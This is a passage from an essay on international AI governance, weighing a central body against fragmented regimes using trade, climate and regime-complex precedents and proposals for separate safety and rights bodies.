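A central body has more authority. The World Trade Organization is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid measures that might conflict with its rules. Environmental governance is spread over hundreds of agreements and has produced contradictions. The Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer partly by encouraging a switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and states took decades to correct this. The dispute over whether to keep or delete users' records could be a similar contradiction in AI governance. Centralisation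 also saves money, since separate organisations compete for the same few machine learning experts, and small states and campaigners cannot afford to attend every meeting.

However, central institutions are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts, while the trade round that began in 1986, with 125 countries, took 91 months. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. A single body also gives lobbyists a single target, although powerful countries and companies can afford to send people to every forum if governance is scattered. Strict rules deter countries from joining a single treaty, and loosening them makes it less effective. Separate treaties would let a powerful state accept at least some of the duties. A public failure by a flagship AI organisation could also discredit better proposals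 later.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body covering "a set of coherent issues" could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad design could be worse than fragmentation. For a combined AI regime, the main question is whether use bans and catastrophic-risk prohibitions form such a set. They concern the same companies, models and logs, and a catastrophe would violate rights on a huge scale. But they require different kinds of judgement, and governments have very different reasons to accept them. Giving more weight to the shared evidence tends to favour a single agency or a shared service, while giving more weight to governments' motives tends to favour twin bodies.

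The main theory of scattered governance comes from Raustiala and Victor, in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004). They define a regime complex as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". Their example was the ownership of plant genes, which at least five sets of international rules governed at once. They were explaining how such systems evolve and did not argue that they work better than one institution. They had four expectations, all of which seem likely to hold for AI:

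- Existing rules constrain new ones. An AI treaty would have to fit around the human rights covenants and the weapons conventions.
- Governments take each issue to the forum that suits them. A government might discuss surveillance only where no one can investigate it.
- Contradictions appear at the "joints" between agreements, so negotiators add savings clauses, which mark where one agreement stops and another applies. In an AI treaty, such a clause could confirm that the human rights treaties still bind a state when it restricts AI research for safety reasons.
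- Negotiators adopt broad wording and leave governments to work out the conflicts in practice. For twin bodies, this means that the first few shared cases would probably matter as much as the treaty's text.

Later work mostly accepts that AI governance is already scattered. Geith's *The AI governance regime complex* (2026) describes a collection of young, partly overlapping arrangements. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) consider strengthening this weak system the most desirable and realistic course, given rivalry between states and the poor condition of international institutions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI governance is the new normal* goes further and urges readers to embrace fragmentation.

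Fragmentation may also be shallower than it looks. Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine major international bodies and reported shared priorities behind different approaches, although the usual accounts had led them to expect that rivalry had driven the bodies apart. This is encouraging for negotiators who want common definitions, but it is weaker evidence about supervision, because governments can agree on priorities and still refuse inspectors.

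Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's AI advisory body, objects that this debate neglects power. He found neither appetite nor funding for an ambitious new institution when governments met for the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024. Private companies make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI, including what to build and when to release it. States can still restrict chips and markets, but they may have little incentive to use those powers for a common end. Dividing the work between a safety board and a rights panel would achieve little if neither could compel a company or a ministry to answer.

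Cihon and colleagues similarly suggested that the problem may be geopolitical rather than structural. In the meantime, they proposed monitoring whether existing bodies contradict one another, coordinate, and fill gaps without a central authority. As of December 2026, the record on filling gaps is poor for both kinds of prohibition.
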